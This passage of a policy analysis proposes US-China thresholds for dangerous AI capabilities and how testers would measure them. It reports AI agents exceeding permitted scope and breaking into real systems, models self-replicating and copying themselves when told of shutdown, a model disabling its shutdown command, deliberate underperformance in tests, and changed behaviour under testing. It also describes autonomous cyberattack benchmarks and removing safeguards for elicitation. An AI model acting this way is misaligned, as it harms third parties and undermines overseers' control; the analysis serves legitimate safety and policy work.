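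A definition could instead cover models that carry out an attack from start to finish. This is easier to test, because the model either takes over the network or it doesn't. California's law leaves out supervised attacks, but the drafter can avoid that gap by requiring the model to work without human help in the test, not in the crime itself. If a model could take over a network alone in a laboratory, its developer would have to act, even if every criminal who used it approved each step. The definition would still leave out a model that was an excellent assistant but couldn't finish an attack alone. That seems an acceptable limitation for a test that both governments could run.

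A model that attacks without being told to is a different problem, because its tendencies matter as well as its capabilities. In an AISI exercise that began on 25 July 2026, models had to break into three simulated environments, and their instructions specified which systems were out of bounds. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI, and the rest involved models from another laboratory. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face.

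OpenAI later tested this tendency by giving models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra is the stronger attacker, so a test of ability can't replace a test of whether a model stays within its instructions. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may recognise that they are in a test.

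The drafter should therefore base the cyberattack threshold on what a model can do alone, and deal with unprompted attacks under loss of control.

### The levels already in use

| Level | Operative words or approach | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Automates operations "against reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Safeguards before release; tight security for the model |
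| OpenAI Critical | Exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Safeguards during development as well |
| EU Code, cyber offence | "Large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", with or without human direction | Assess the risk and keep it acceptable |
| Shanghai-Concordia yellow line | Early warning, read together with the setting and likely users | Stronger safeguards |
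| Shanghai-Concordia red line | Intolerable outcome, read in the same way | Suspend development, deployment or both |

The EU category is the broadest and the least useful as a threshold, because each developer decides what is acceptable. The Shanghai framework has a more useful structure. When Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models against it in July 2025, none crossed even the yellow line for cyberattack. But the tests took place nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the result is a poor guide to where today's models would fall.

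OpenAI's levels are the most specific, but the company has described its High level in two ways. Its framework describes High in terms of automation. OpenAI later said that High also includes models that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, which covers help to human attackers. The same statement includes models that can exploit unknown flaws in "well-defended systems", which sounds close to the Critical level. Negotiators would get a different threshold depending on which description they copied.

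OpenAI also sets a much higher threshold for harm than California's 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Its framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be catastrophic under California's definition but fall well short of severe harm under OpenAI's.

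#### Why Astra counts as Critical

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model, having assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and its other earlier models as no higher than High. Its evidence included two long tests on widely used software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not give the model any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through the protections of a browser version that lacked some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

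Irregular, a security company that tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, reports more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target.

OpenAI and Irregular may both be right, since they tested different systems and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. One browser and one operating system are also a small sample of "many" critical systems, though OpenAI relied on other tests too. Another company with the same results could argue that its model was only High without contradicting the wording.

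Despite the label, OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, after delaying parts of its development and deciding that the new safeguards were sufficient. The company limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A bilateral text would have to state whether restricted access is enough at the upper level. It should also define its levels in its own words instead of referring to OpenAI's, because OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

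### What AISI has measured

The most useful public measurements come from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that AISI built. It has about 20 computers, and an attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts.

| Model | Reported | Attempts completed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 |
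| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, open-weight) | July 2026 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the company network simulation. Its newer version also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. GPT-5.5 completed the company network simulation in 2 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

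AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together. This is an encouraging precedent for governments testing a Chinese model to a common standard, although no Chinese body took part. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It did much worse at turning known software flaws into working attacks, never reaching the most serious outcome in 41 tasks, while the strongest models reached it in about 20. Moonshot has since published the weights, as TechInformed reports.

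These results do not show that any of the models could take over a well-run company's network. The test network has no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also built in a route for an attacker to find, and the model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first.

A model that can finish the simulation is not necessarily catastrophic. Epoch AI notes sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is some evidence that attacking an undefended network is too easy a test to set the threshold for catastrophe. The evidence isn't strong, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and attackers may need time to learn how to use it.

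AISI also estimates how quickly these skills are growing, by measuring the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

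The difference between these estimates matters to a negotiator. If a model could do one-hour tasks at the start of 18 months of talks, its successor at the end could do five-hour tasks on the slower estimate and fourteen-hour tasks on the faster one. Every new frontier model might exceed a threshold by the time the two sides signed, even if that threshold looked distant when the talks began.

### Filling in the details

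A drafter might start with this sentence:

> A model reaches the threshold if it completes a multi-stage attack on a defended network without human help.

It is less precise than it sounds because it doesn't specify the type of network, how well the network is defended, how often the model must succeed, or how much money the model may spend. These choices greatly change which models qualify.

| Version | Models included on published results | Main weakness |
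|---|---|---|
| Takes over AISI's undefended company network at least once in ten attempts | Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 and several other closed models | Includes a model that anyone can already download |
| Does so in at least half of ten attempts | The newer Mythos Preview and at least one other closed model | An attacker with a less reliable model can keep trying |
| Also takes over the industrial system | The newer Mythos Preview | Still has no defenders |
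| Takes over a network with active defenders | None shown | Needs a new test |
| Exploits unknown flaws in hardened, widely used software | Astra, by OpenAI's account | Depends on what "hardened" means |

#### Success rate

Ten attempts are too few for any of these rules. By a standard calculation, a model that succeeds once in ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. For a model that succeeds six times, the range is about 26% to 88%. If a model's true rate is 10%, about one in three ten-attempt tests would show no successes. With thirty attempts per test, that would fall to about one in twenty-four.

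A model with a low success rate can still be dangerous, because a criminal attacking thousands of poorly protected companies doesn't mind if nine attempts in ten fail. Failure matters more on a defended network, where the first failed attempt may alert the security team. The threshold should therefore require only a low success rate, and the test should count an attempt as failed if the defenders detect the model in time to stop it.

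#### Cost

A model may succeed only if it can work for a very long time, so testers need a spending limit. AISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt on its network, and the results were still improving at that limit. A limit in dollars would be fairer to defenders, because attackers pay in money, not tokens. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make 71 with the DeepSeek model. The extra attempts would help if failure was mostly bad luck, but not if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

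As prices fall, more models would cross a threshold with a fixed dollar limit. This is reasonable, since a cheaper attack is a greater danger. A model may also cross the threshold after release without a change to its weights. Lawfare notes that security researchers are getting better at using open-weight models to find flaws. Developers should therefore repeat the test after release.

#### Defence and target

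The threshold depends most on how well the target network is defended. If the network has no defenders, models already on sale meet the threshold, and a duty to withhold them would be late and unpopular. If the network must be "fully hardened", Irregular's results suggest that even Astra might not meet it. Kimi K3 would fall further short, since Irregular found that it solved none of the challenges on real systems.

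The type of target in the threshold should reflect how much harm an attack on it could cause. An attack on an office network puts data and money at risk, while an attack on a water plant or hospital could kill people. OpenAI's scenarios for a cyber catastrophe are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

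These points suggest two levels. The lower one could read:

> A model reaches the lower level if it takes over a simulated company network without human help in at least one of thirty attempts. Each attempt starts from one computer on the network, with the model's safeguards off and no active defenders, and costs no more than $10,000.

And the upper level:

> A model reaches the upper level if, with its safeguards off and within the same limits, it disables a simulated power, water, hospital or payment system that has up-to-date software and a professional security team.

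The numbers are illustrative. Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 would probably reach the lower level, which would require developers to test the model, add safeguards and notify their own government. Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3's weights, so its duties would have to begin with its next model. The upper level would require a developer to keep the weights private and restrict access. No published test shows a model reaching it. Astra may be the closest, but a model attacking a defended network would have to evade detection, and Irregular found that Astra succeeded at only 52% of tasks that involved doing so, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol.

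As in biology, the lower level would be the greatest burden for Chinese companies that publish weights. American companies would probably reach the upper level first, so each side would accept some burden. This may make the two levels easier to negotiate together than separately.

### What the UN norms offer

The closest language both governments have accepted is a set of eleven voluntary UN norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. A group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on them in 2015. The General Assembly endorsed them by consensus that December, and all UN members reaffirmed them in 2021.

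Under the best-known norm, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that breaches its international obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs the services it provides to the public. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, though UN texts give examples such as energy, water, health care and finance. A drafter could use those examples for the targets in the upper level without requiring either government to accept a new idea.

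The norm restrains conduct, however, and it has large gaps. A state can gain access to a power grid and wait without yet damaging anything, which is roughly what the United States accuses Volt Typhoon of doing. The words "intentionally" and "knowingly" also require proof of intent, the same problem that weakened the 2015 understanding on commercial theft.

A less famous norm, that states should "seek to prevent the proliferation of malicious ICT tools and techniques" (ICT means information and communications technology), applies more directly to AI models. A general-purpose model isn't itself a malicious tool, but it could serve as one if it can disable a hospital's computers for anyone who asks. American and Chinese officials could present the cyberattack threshold as a way to carry out this promise. The norm also supports a rule about what companies release, without requiring either government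 to discuss its own hacking.

Another norm encourages states to report software flaws responsibly. This will matter when developers test models at the upper level, because a successful test can produce a weapon. Astra found two unknown flaws during a single OpenAI benchmark, and OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days, and American analysts suspect that state hackers benefit. The American government has a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for use. A bilateral text should require developers to report flaws promptly to the software's maker, wherever that maker is based.

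### Exempting government operations

Neither government is likely to sign a definition that limits its intelligence agencies or armed forces. It is unclear whether a definition that exempts them would still be useful.

The definition would still restrict companies if the exemption covers only what an agency does with a model, not how a company releases one. An American company could then supply a restricted model to the US military, and a Chinese company could do the same for a Chinese ministry. Neither could publish the weights of a model at the upper level or sell the public unrestricted access to it. Criminals and terrorists would find such models harder to get, which is what Bessent says he wants. But a definition with this exemption would not address the attack each country probably fears most, one by the other's government, so officials should describe it as a limit on proliferation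 and not as a cyber truce.

Contractors could make the exemption much broader than it looks. Files leaked in February 2024 showed a private Chinese company, i-Soon, selling hacking services to police and security agencies. The US government also buys hacking tools from private firms. If any company with a government customer counted as part of the state, a developer could avoid its duties by signing one contract. The exemption should apply only to work that an agency has ordered and controls, and end when the contractor uses the model for anyone else.

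A government's use of another country's models needs separate treatment. Anthropic has accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of using its Claude model in a hacking campaign that the company calls GTG-1002. An exemption for state operations must not give foreign agencies a right to use a company's models, or stop the company from blocking those agencies.

The exemption also should not cover the safekeeping of models. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools obtained from the US National Security Agency. Within weeks, other attackers used one of them in WannaCry, malicious software that spread to about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals and the payment systems at petrol stations in China. The United States later blamed North Korea. The agency had kept the tool for its own operations, which the exemption would allow, but most of the victims had nothing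 to do with those operations.

A stolen model could be worse than a stolen hacking tool, because it can look for a new flaw after a software update fixes the one it was exploiting. Both governments therefore have a selfish reason to accept a duty to secure any model at the upper level, including those their own agencies use. Neither could easily check that the other was complying, because inspectors would have to enter the places where the other prepares its cyberattacks.

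## Deciding what else to include and what to leave out

Officials and experts have proposed many subjects for the talks besides biological weapons and cyberattack, including loss of control, military AI, mass persuasion, political content, stolen models, open-weight releases and unemployment. A drafter can judge each one by asking whether both governments recognise the harm, whether testers can measure it, and whether adding it would prevent agreement on the rest.

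### Loss of control as a shared worry

Both governments already talk about control. Xi uses the phrase "human control", and Bessent spoke in November of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Chinese experts are more specific. In the views that AI Safety in China collected in May, Cai Cuihong listed loss of control in autonomous systems among high-risk issues, and Sun Chenghao named loss of control over AI agents as a risk that crosses borders. Xiao Qian gave the reason that concerns the two governments most directly, that one of them could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. This is easier to imagine now that OpenAI's agents have broken into an Australian government portal and several American government sites, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping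 aos EUA para manter a IA* recalls. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have had to decide whether someone had ordered it.

Three American policy researchers went to Shanghai and Beijing in late April 2026 to argue for cooperation on this risk. They spoke at two forums and met privately with researchers, officials and industry representatives. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), Kelly, Beall and Elmgren report that they found a basis for structured dialogue. That is encouraging, but they went to argue for such a dialogue, and their account doesn't list any specific point that a Chinese expert accepted. It supports putting loss of control on the agenda, but doesn't show that anyone in Beijing would accept a particular threshold.

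Nobody can test a model for loss of control directly, because control depends on the people and tools supervising the model as well as on the model. Testers look instead for abilities that would make control harder to keep:

- self-replication, in which a model copies itself to another computer and starts the copy, so that switching off the original no longer stops it;
- evading oversight, for example by hiding what it does or by scoring low in tests on purpose;
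- automating AI research, which could produce new models faster than people can check them.

### What the self-replication tests found

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the best-known tests of self-replication. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself, and did not intervene. They counted an attempt as a success if it produced a separate, working copy. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10, and neither model ever refused.

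In a larger study in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 32 systems ten trials each, and 11 of them replicated. One had only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. The researchers also report cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit instruction after learning that people planned to shut it down.

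The claim that AI has crossed a red line is much stronger than this evidence supports. In the main trials, the researchers had asked for the copying, and nobody tried to stop it. In the 2024 study, the model started in the folder that held its own files and mostly had to copy them and start programs. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades. Ten trials per model are also too few for a precise success rate.

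The results also don't show that OpenAI and Google were wrong to rate their own models as low risks. Pan and colleagues mainly chose open-weight models because a copy of a closed model would still depend on the company's server. To make an independent copy of itself, a closed model would first have to steal its own weights.

The Fudan results are more useful as a warning about wording. The 2025 study defines self-replication as creating "a running, separated copy" with the same functionality, on a device that the system can already access. Small models met that definition more than a year and a half ago. If a treaty used it, almost every good open-weight model would probably qualify, and officials would learn very little from the threshold.

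The UK AI Security Institute has used a harder standard. Its tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy running. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the institute reported that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. But the tasks are simplified, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The models were also weakest at the last stages, copying themselves onto new machines and staying there.

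#### Ability and tendency

Shanghai AI Laboratory has tried to measure what models do when nobody asks them to replicate, which neither the main Fudan trials nor the British tests show. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of an online service and told them to keep it fast as traffic rose, without mentioning copying. Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both made copies of themselves in all ten trials, but only Qwen made more than the job required, and it did so every time. A test that recorded only whether the models could replicate would have given both the same result.

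More than half of the 21 models in the study showed what Zhang and colleagues call a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. This is less alarming than it sounds, because running extra copies is the normal way to handle heavy traffic and the models had permission to manage the service. Some of the excess may be poor judgement about how many copies were enough. The measure can also miss disobedience. When the researchers forbade the models to use the cluster's resources, a rule that conflicted with the task, OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials instead of 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial, though never more than the job needed. An official concerned about obedience would rank the two models differently from one concerned about runaway growth.

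*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a self-replication test in Shanghai AI Laboratory's general assessment of frontier models. Since a government-backed Chinese institution already tests for this capability, American negotiators would not have to introduce the idea of measuring it.

A drafter could write the lower level like this:

> A model reaches the lower level if, with its safeguards off and without human help, it can obtain computing power, copy itself there, and keep the copy running for a week while the network's operators try to remove it.

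And the upper level:

> A model reaches the upper level if, during an ordinary task, it breaks into or copies itself to a system that its instructions put off limits.

The period of a week is only an example. If the developer plans to publish a model's weights, testers should give the model a copy, because anyone could do the same after release. If the model is closed, they should require it to get past the company's security to obtain the weights. The definition's upper level also covers attacks that nobody ordered, like the one on Hugging Face.

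Testers can show that a model has reached the upper level more easily than they can show that it hasn't. A model that never misbehaves in 10,000 tests could still misbehave in as many as about 300 of every million tasks. The two governments would have to agree on how many tests are enough.

### Evading oversight and automating research

A model that was very good at evading oversight could stay below a threshold for that ability by hiding it during the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that some models can deliberately score low when told to. It then searched more than 2,700 records of its own past tests for signs of models doing so unprompted and found none, though a few models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The automated monitor it used could have missed models that didn't write down their reasons. For now, this ability is more useful as a reason to doubt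 low scores on other tests than as part of the definition.

Automating AI research should be left out for a different reason, which is that a limit on it would probably prevent agreement on the rest of the text. It isn't harmful in itself, and AI companies in both countries want it. Testers can measure parts of it. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that take a person an hour, and by mid-2025 they did so more than 40% of the time, according to the British report. But a duty to hold back such a model would require American companies to give up the ability most likely to preserve their lead, and Chinese companies to give up their best chance of catching up. The two governments could still discuss the subject, and each could require its own companies to report progress domestically.

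### Why military use belongs in a separate text

The Straits Times reported that, in one of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen understanding, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This restricts how an armed force uses AI and doesn't describe what a model can do. Suppose a general uses a commercial model to choose targets. She reviews every target on Monday, then sets the system to approve them automatically on Tuesday. Only Tuesday's operation would break the rule, but no test of the model could detect the difference, because the model is the same on both days. The rule would also forbid using a simple program to start a war when a radar detects an aircraft, even though that program isn't a frontier model.

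The two governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human participation is enough, and neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as Udinmwen points out. Armed forces are unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine their systems. If one text covered both subjects, a dispute about drones could delay the part about biological weapons.

There is also a precedent for keeping them apart, since Biden and Xi made their 2024 statement on nuclear weapons without defining any dangerous model. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the White House said they also stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That wording is too vague to test but easy to agree to. Officials could build on the statement, perhaps alongside the memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries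 have promised to conclude.

The main drawback of leaving out military use is that the definition wouldn't cover some of the most dangerous users. Kitsch Liao told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said there are too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. If military use is covered in a separate text, both governments can neglect that text while claiming progress on AI safety. So far they haven't even put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.

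The incident channel can make up for part of that loss. The two sides could agree to use it whenever a civilian or military AI system acts outside its instructions and affects the other country. That wouldn't limit how either army uses AI, but it would address Xiao's fear that one side might mistake an accident for an attack.

### Five additions likely to divide the two sides

The remaining candidates have supporters, but the two governments want them included for different reasons or disagree about whether they are dangers. Some of the motives in the table are inferences from each side's existing rules and interests, since neither government has published a position on the whole list.

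| Candidate | Chinese reasons | American reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale persuasion | For: experts want cooperation on deepfakes and disinformation | For: fear of foreign influence campaigns. Against: fear of limits on speech |
| Political content and social stability | For: domestic rules already require developers to control it | Against: the Constitution protects political speech |
| Model theft and distillation | Against: it would read as an accusation against Chinese companies | For: it would protect the American lead |
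| Open-weight release | Against: many Chinese companies compete by publishing weights | For: nobody can recall a dangerous model. Against: the administration promotes American open models |
| Job losses | For: experts list employment as a shared problem | Against: Trump opposes international rules that might slow AI |

**Persuasion** is the strongest of the five candidates, because researchers can measure it. The UK AI Security Institute compared people's political attitudes before and after they talked to a model, and found that larger models shifted those attitudes more. Training a model specifically to persuade mattered even more than size, so small open-source models could rival much bigger ones. The European code and DeepSeek's release policy both list manipulation as one of the main dangers of AI.

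But nobody has shown how large a change in opinion would be a catastrophe. In a separate British experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet. That doesn't rule out harm from a model trained to deceive, but it doesn't give drafters a numerical threshold comparable to 50 deaths. A threshold for persuasion would also invite a dispute about which opinions people should hold.

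The dispute would be worse if the text covered political content directly, because a model that satisfied Chinese regulators could repeat the Communist Party positions that American critics complain about. Chinese officials may not need a separate entry to raise the subject. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the September talks already mentioned jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI, a phrase that could cover political jokes as well as bomb recipes.

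Theft and distillation are conduct rather than capabilities. A stolen or copied model that is dangerous will meet one of the other thresholds when someone tests it. American officials would therefore lose little by leaving theft out, as long as the text requires developers to secure any model at the upper level. That requirement would protect American companies without China having to admit that its companies steal. Trade officials and the courts can continue to handle the dispute over distillation.

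Publishing weights is also a choice about release rather than an ability. The American case for including it is technically sound, because a developer can't undo a release. But most open-weight models don't have catastrophic capabilities, and listing their release as a danger would confirm Cai's fear that governments will treat all open-source AI as a security problem. Requiring developers to keep the weights of upper-level models private would already cover the dangerous cases.

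Unemployment doesn't belong in the definition, even though it could affect far more people than most of the dangers on the list, and Sun Chenghao is right that both countries will have to manage it. No one can use labour statistics to attribute job losses to one model, and no developer could test for those losses before release. The September texts provide for an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits, so officials can discuss unemployment without defining it as a catastrophic capability.

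### The shortest list, and what it leaves out

Three entries remain: help with biological weapons, autonomous cyberattack, and a narrow form of loss of control covering self-replication and attacks that nobody ordered. Chemical weapons can go in the first entry, because both countries belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and developers often test for the two together. The loss-of-control entry is the weakest because its tests are still immature, but both sides recognise the harm, and an entry this narrow shouldn't prevent agreement on the other two.

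There is a serious argument that such a short list would be dangerous. Kelly and colleagues call loss of control AI's "biggest risk", and copying files to another computer is only a small part of it. The larger fear is that AI systems will take over improving AI and become too capable for people to correct, even if they never leave their company's servers. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than they are. A model could do most of a laboratory's research and still fall below every threshold on the list.

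The way the list is chosen makes it likely to omit the automation of AI research. Asking what testers can measure favours dangers that people already understand. Asking what both governments will accept favours dangers that neither is pursuing, such as terrorists using a virus. Automating AI research doesn't meet this second criterion because companies in both countries are racing to achieve it, and the race is a large part of what makes it dangerous.

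An official list could make matters worse. Companies would focus their testing on the three entries, and if a model passed, they could advertise it as free of catastrophic capabilities. If their government wanted to slow them down, they would say they had already met the international standard.

These objections are strong, but a longer list would still be harder to agree on, and if the negotiation failed, there would be no shared threshold for biological weapons or cyberattack either. The two governments should state in the text that a model below every threshold may still be dangerous and that they have not settled how to treat automated AI research. They should also commit to reviewing the list every year. The review would help only if they were willing to add a capability that their own companies were about to reach.

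## Testing models against the definition in both countries

An American team and a Chinese team could honestly apply the same definition to the same model and reach opposite verdicts. Something close to this happened in spring 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's published test scores put the model about two months behind the best American models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran its own tests in April and put the gap at about eight months. Neither was applying a definition of danger, but if an agreement had set a threshold at the level American models reached in December 2025, V4 Pro would have been above it on DeepSeek's figures and below it on CAISI's.

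### Where two honest teams diverge

A model meets the lower cyberattack threshold drafted earlier if it can take over a simulated company network in at least one of thirty attempts, with its safeguards off and for no more than $10,000 per attempt. This threshold is more detailed than most diplomatic texts, but testers would still have to make choices at every step.

1. They get the model running. CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out configuration errors. A team that skipped this check could mistake a faulty installation for a weak model.
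2. They switch the safeguards off. A developer can supply a version that doesn't refuse. Outsiders have to find a prompt that gets around the refusals, or retrain the model, and a half-successful attempt leaves it refusing some of the steps.
3. They connect the model to tools. CAISI used a simple standard program that lets the model think, act and read the result in a loop. Another team might add specialist hacking software.
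4. They write the instructions, in English or Chinese. Small changes in wording can matter a lot. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved performance on many tasks.
5. They set a budget. CAISI allowed 1 million tokens on its cyber benchmark, weighted by type. A model that needs twice as many will fail, however capable it is.
6. They score the attempts. One team may count a takeover that crashes the network as a success, and the other may not.
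7. They turn the scores into a verdict, which depends on how many attempts they made and who has to prove what.

Steps 2 to 5 are elicitation, and mistakes in them usually lower the score. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on one programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and budget. So when two teams get different scores for the same model, the higher score is usually the better guide to what the model can do, unless the model saw the answers in training.

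A government testing a model from its own country would have little reason to try hard, so the agreement should specify a minimum effort. Tse and colleagues offer useful terms for this, distinguishing ordinary users who rely on published tricks, skilled developers with modest computing power, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors with means comparable to the developer's. They would judge an open-weight model by what the last group could get out of it, because one such group can strip the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. They warn that ordinary tests show only the least a model can do, and that testers have to try modifying the model to learn more.

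Tests of behaviour leave even more room for interpretation. Fangcun AI, a Chinese testing company, warned a DeepSeek model that it would be shut down but did not clearly tell it how to respond. In some cases the model disabled the shutdown command and kept working, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). One team could record this as loss of control and another as the result of an unclear instruction. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test, so two teams could follow the same procedure and still get different behaviour.

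### How many attempts a verdict needs

Chance alone can separate two teams that have made all the same choices. Suppose a model reaches a threshold if it succeeds at least 50% of the time, and testers give it ten attempts. One model succeeds three times and another six. The Wilson interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true success rates that would be reasonably consistent with each result:

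(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For three successes in ten attempts, this becomes:

(0.3 + 0.192 ± 1.96 × √(0.021 + 0.0096)) ÷ 1.384 = 0.11 to 0.60

The first model's true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and the second's, with six successes, from about 31% to 83%. Both ranges include the 50% threshold, so ten attempts can't show whether either model is above or below it. Britain's AI Security Institute reported the same two scores for two versions of Mythos Preview on its simulated company network, so those attempts alone don't prove that the newer version was better.

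The two results could even come from the same model. If its true success rate is 45% and each country gives it ten attempts, there is about a one-in-seven chance that one team will see three or fewer successes and the other six or more. If the rule is "at least five successes out of ten", the two teams will reach opposite verdicts about half the time.

More attempts narrow the ranges:

| Attempts | Range if 30% succeed | Range if 60% succeed |
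|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 30 | 17% to 48% | 42% to 75% |
| 50 | 19% to 44% | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 22% to 40% | 50.2% to 69% |

After 50 attempts, the ranges no longer overlap, so the two models are clearly different. Showing which side of the 50% threshold each model is on takes about 25 attempts for the weaker model, at 30%, and 97 for the stronger one, at 60%, because 60% is closer to the threshold. But a model with a true rate of 60% would have only about an even chance of producing a clear result in 97 attempts. Testers would need about 200 attempts for an 80% chance.

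A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, so 200 attempts would cost $17,000. If each attempt used the full $10,000 that the draft threshold allows, 200 attempts would cost $2 million. Governments could afford this for a few important models but probably not for every release. It would be cheaper to start with thirty attempts and continue only if the range still includes the threshold.

As with the biology trial, the result also depends on the burden of proof. If a developer must act unless testers can rule out a 50% success rate, both models trigger the duty after ten attempts. If the developer must act only when testers have proved such a rate, neither does. The agreement should also specify the formula for calculating the range, since the more cautious method used for the earlier cyberattack figures gives a wider range for six successes in ten, about 26% to 88%.

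These calculations treat each attempt as an independent trial on the same network. A hundred attempts on one network would provide little evidence of how a model would perform on others, so the two governments would learn more if each built several networks and spread the attempts among them.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published more on Chinese models than any other government body in the United States. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. That November, CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The evaluation of V4 Pro followed in spring 2026, and it shows how the choice of tests can create a gap of several months:

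| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32%, estimated from a subset |
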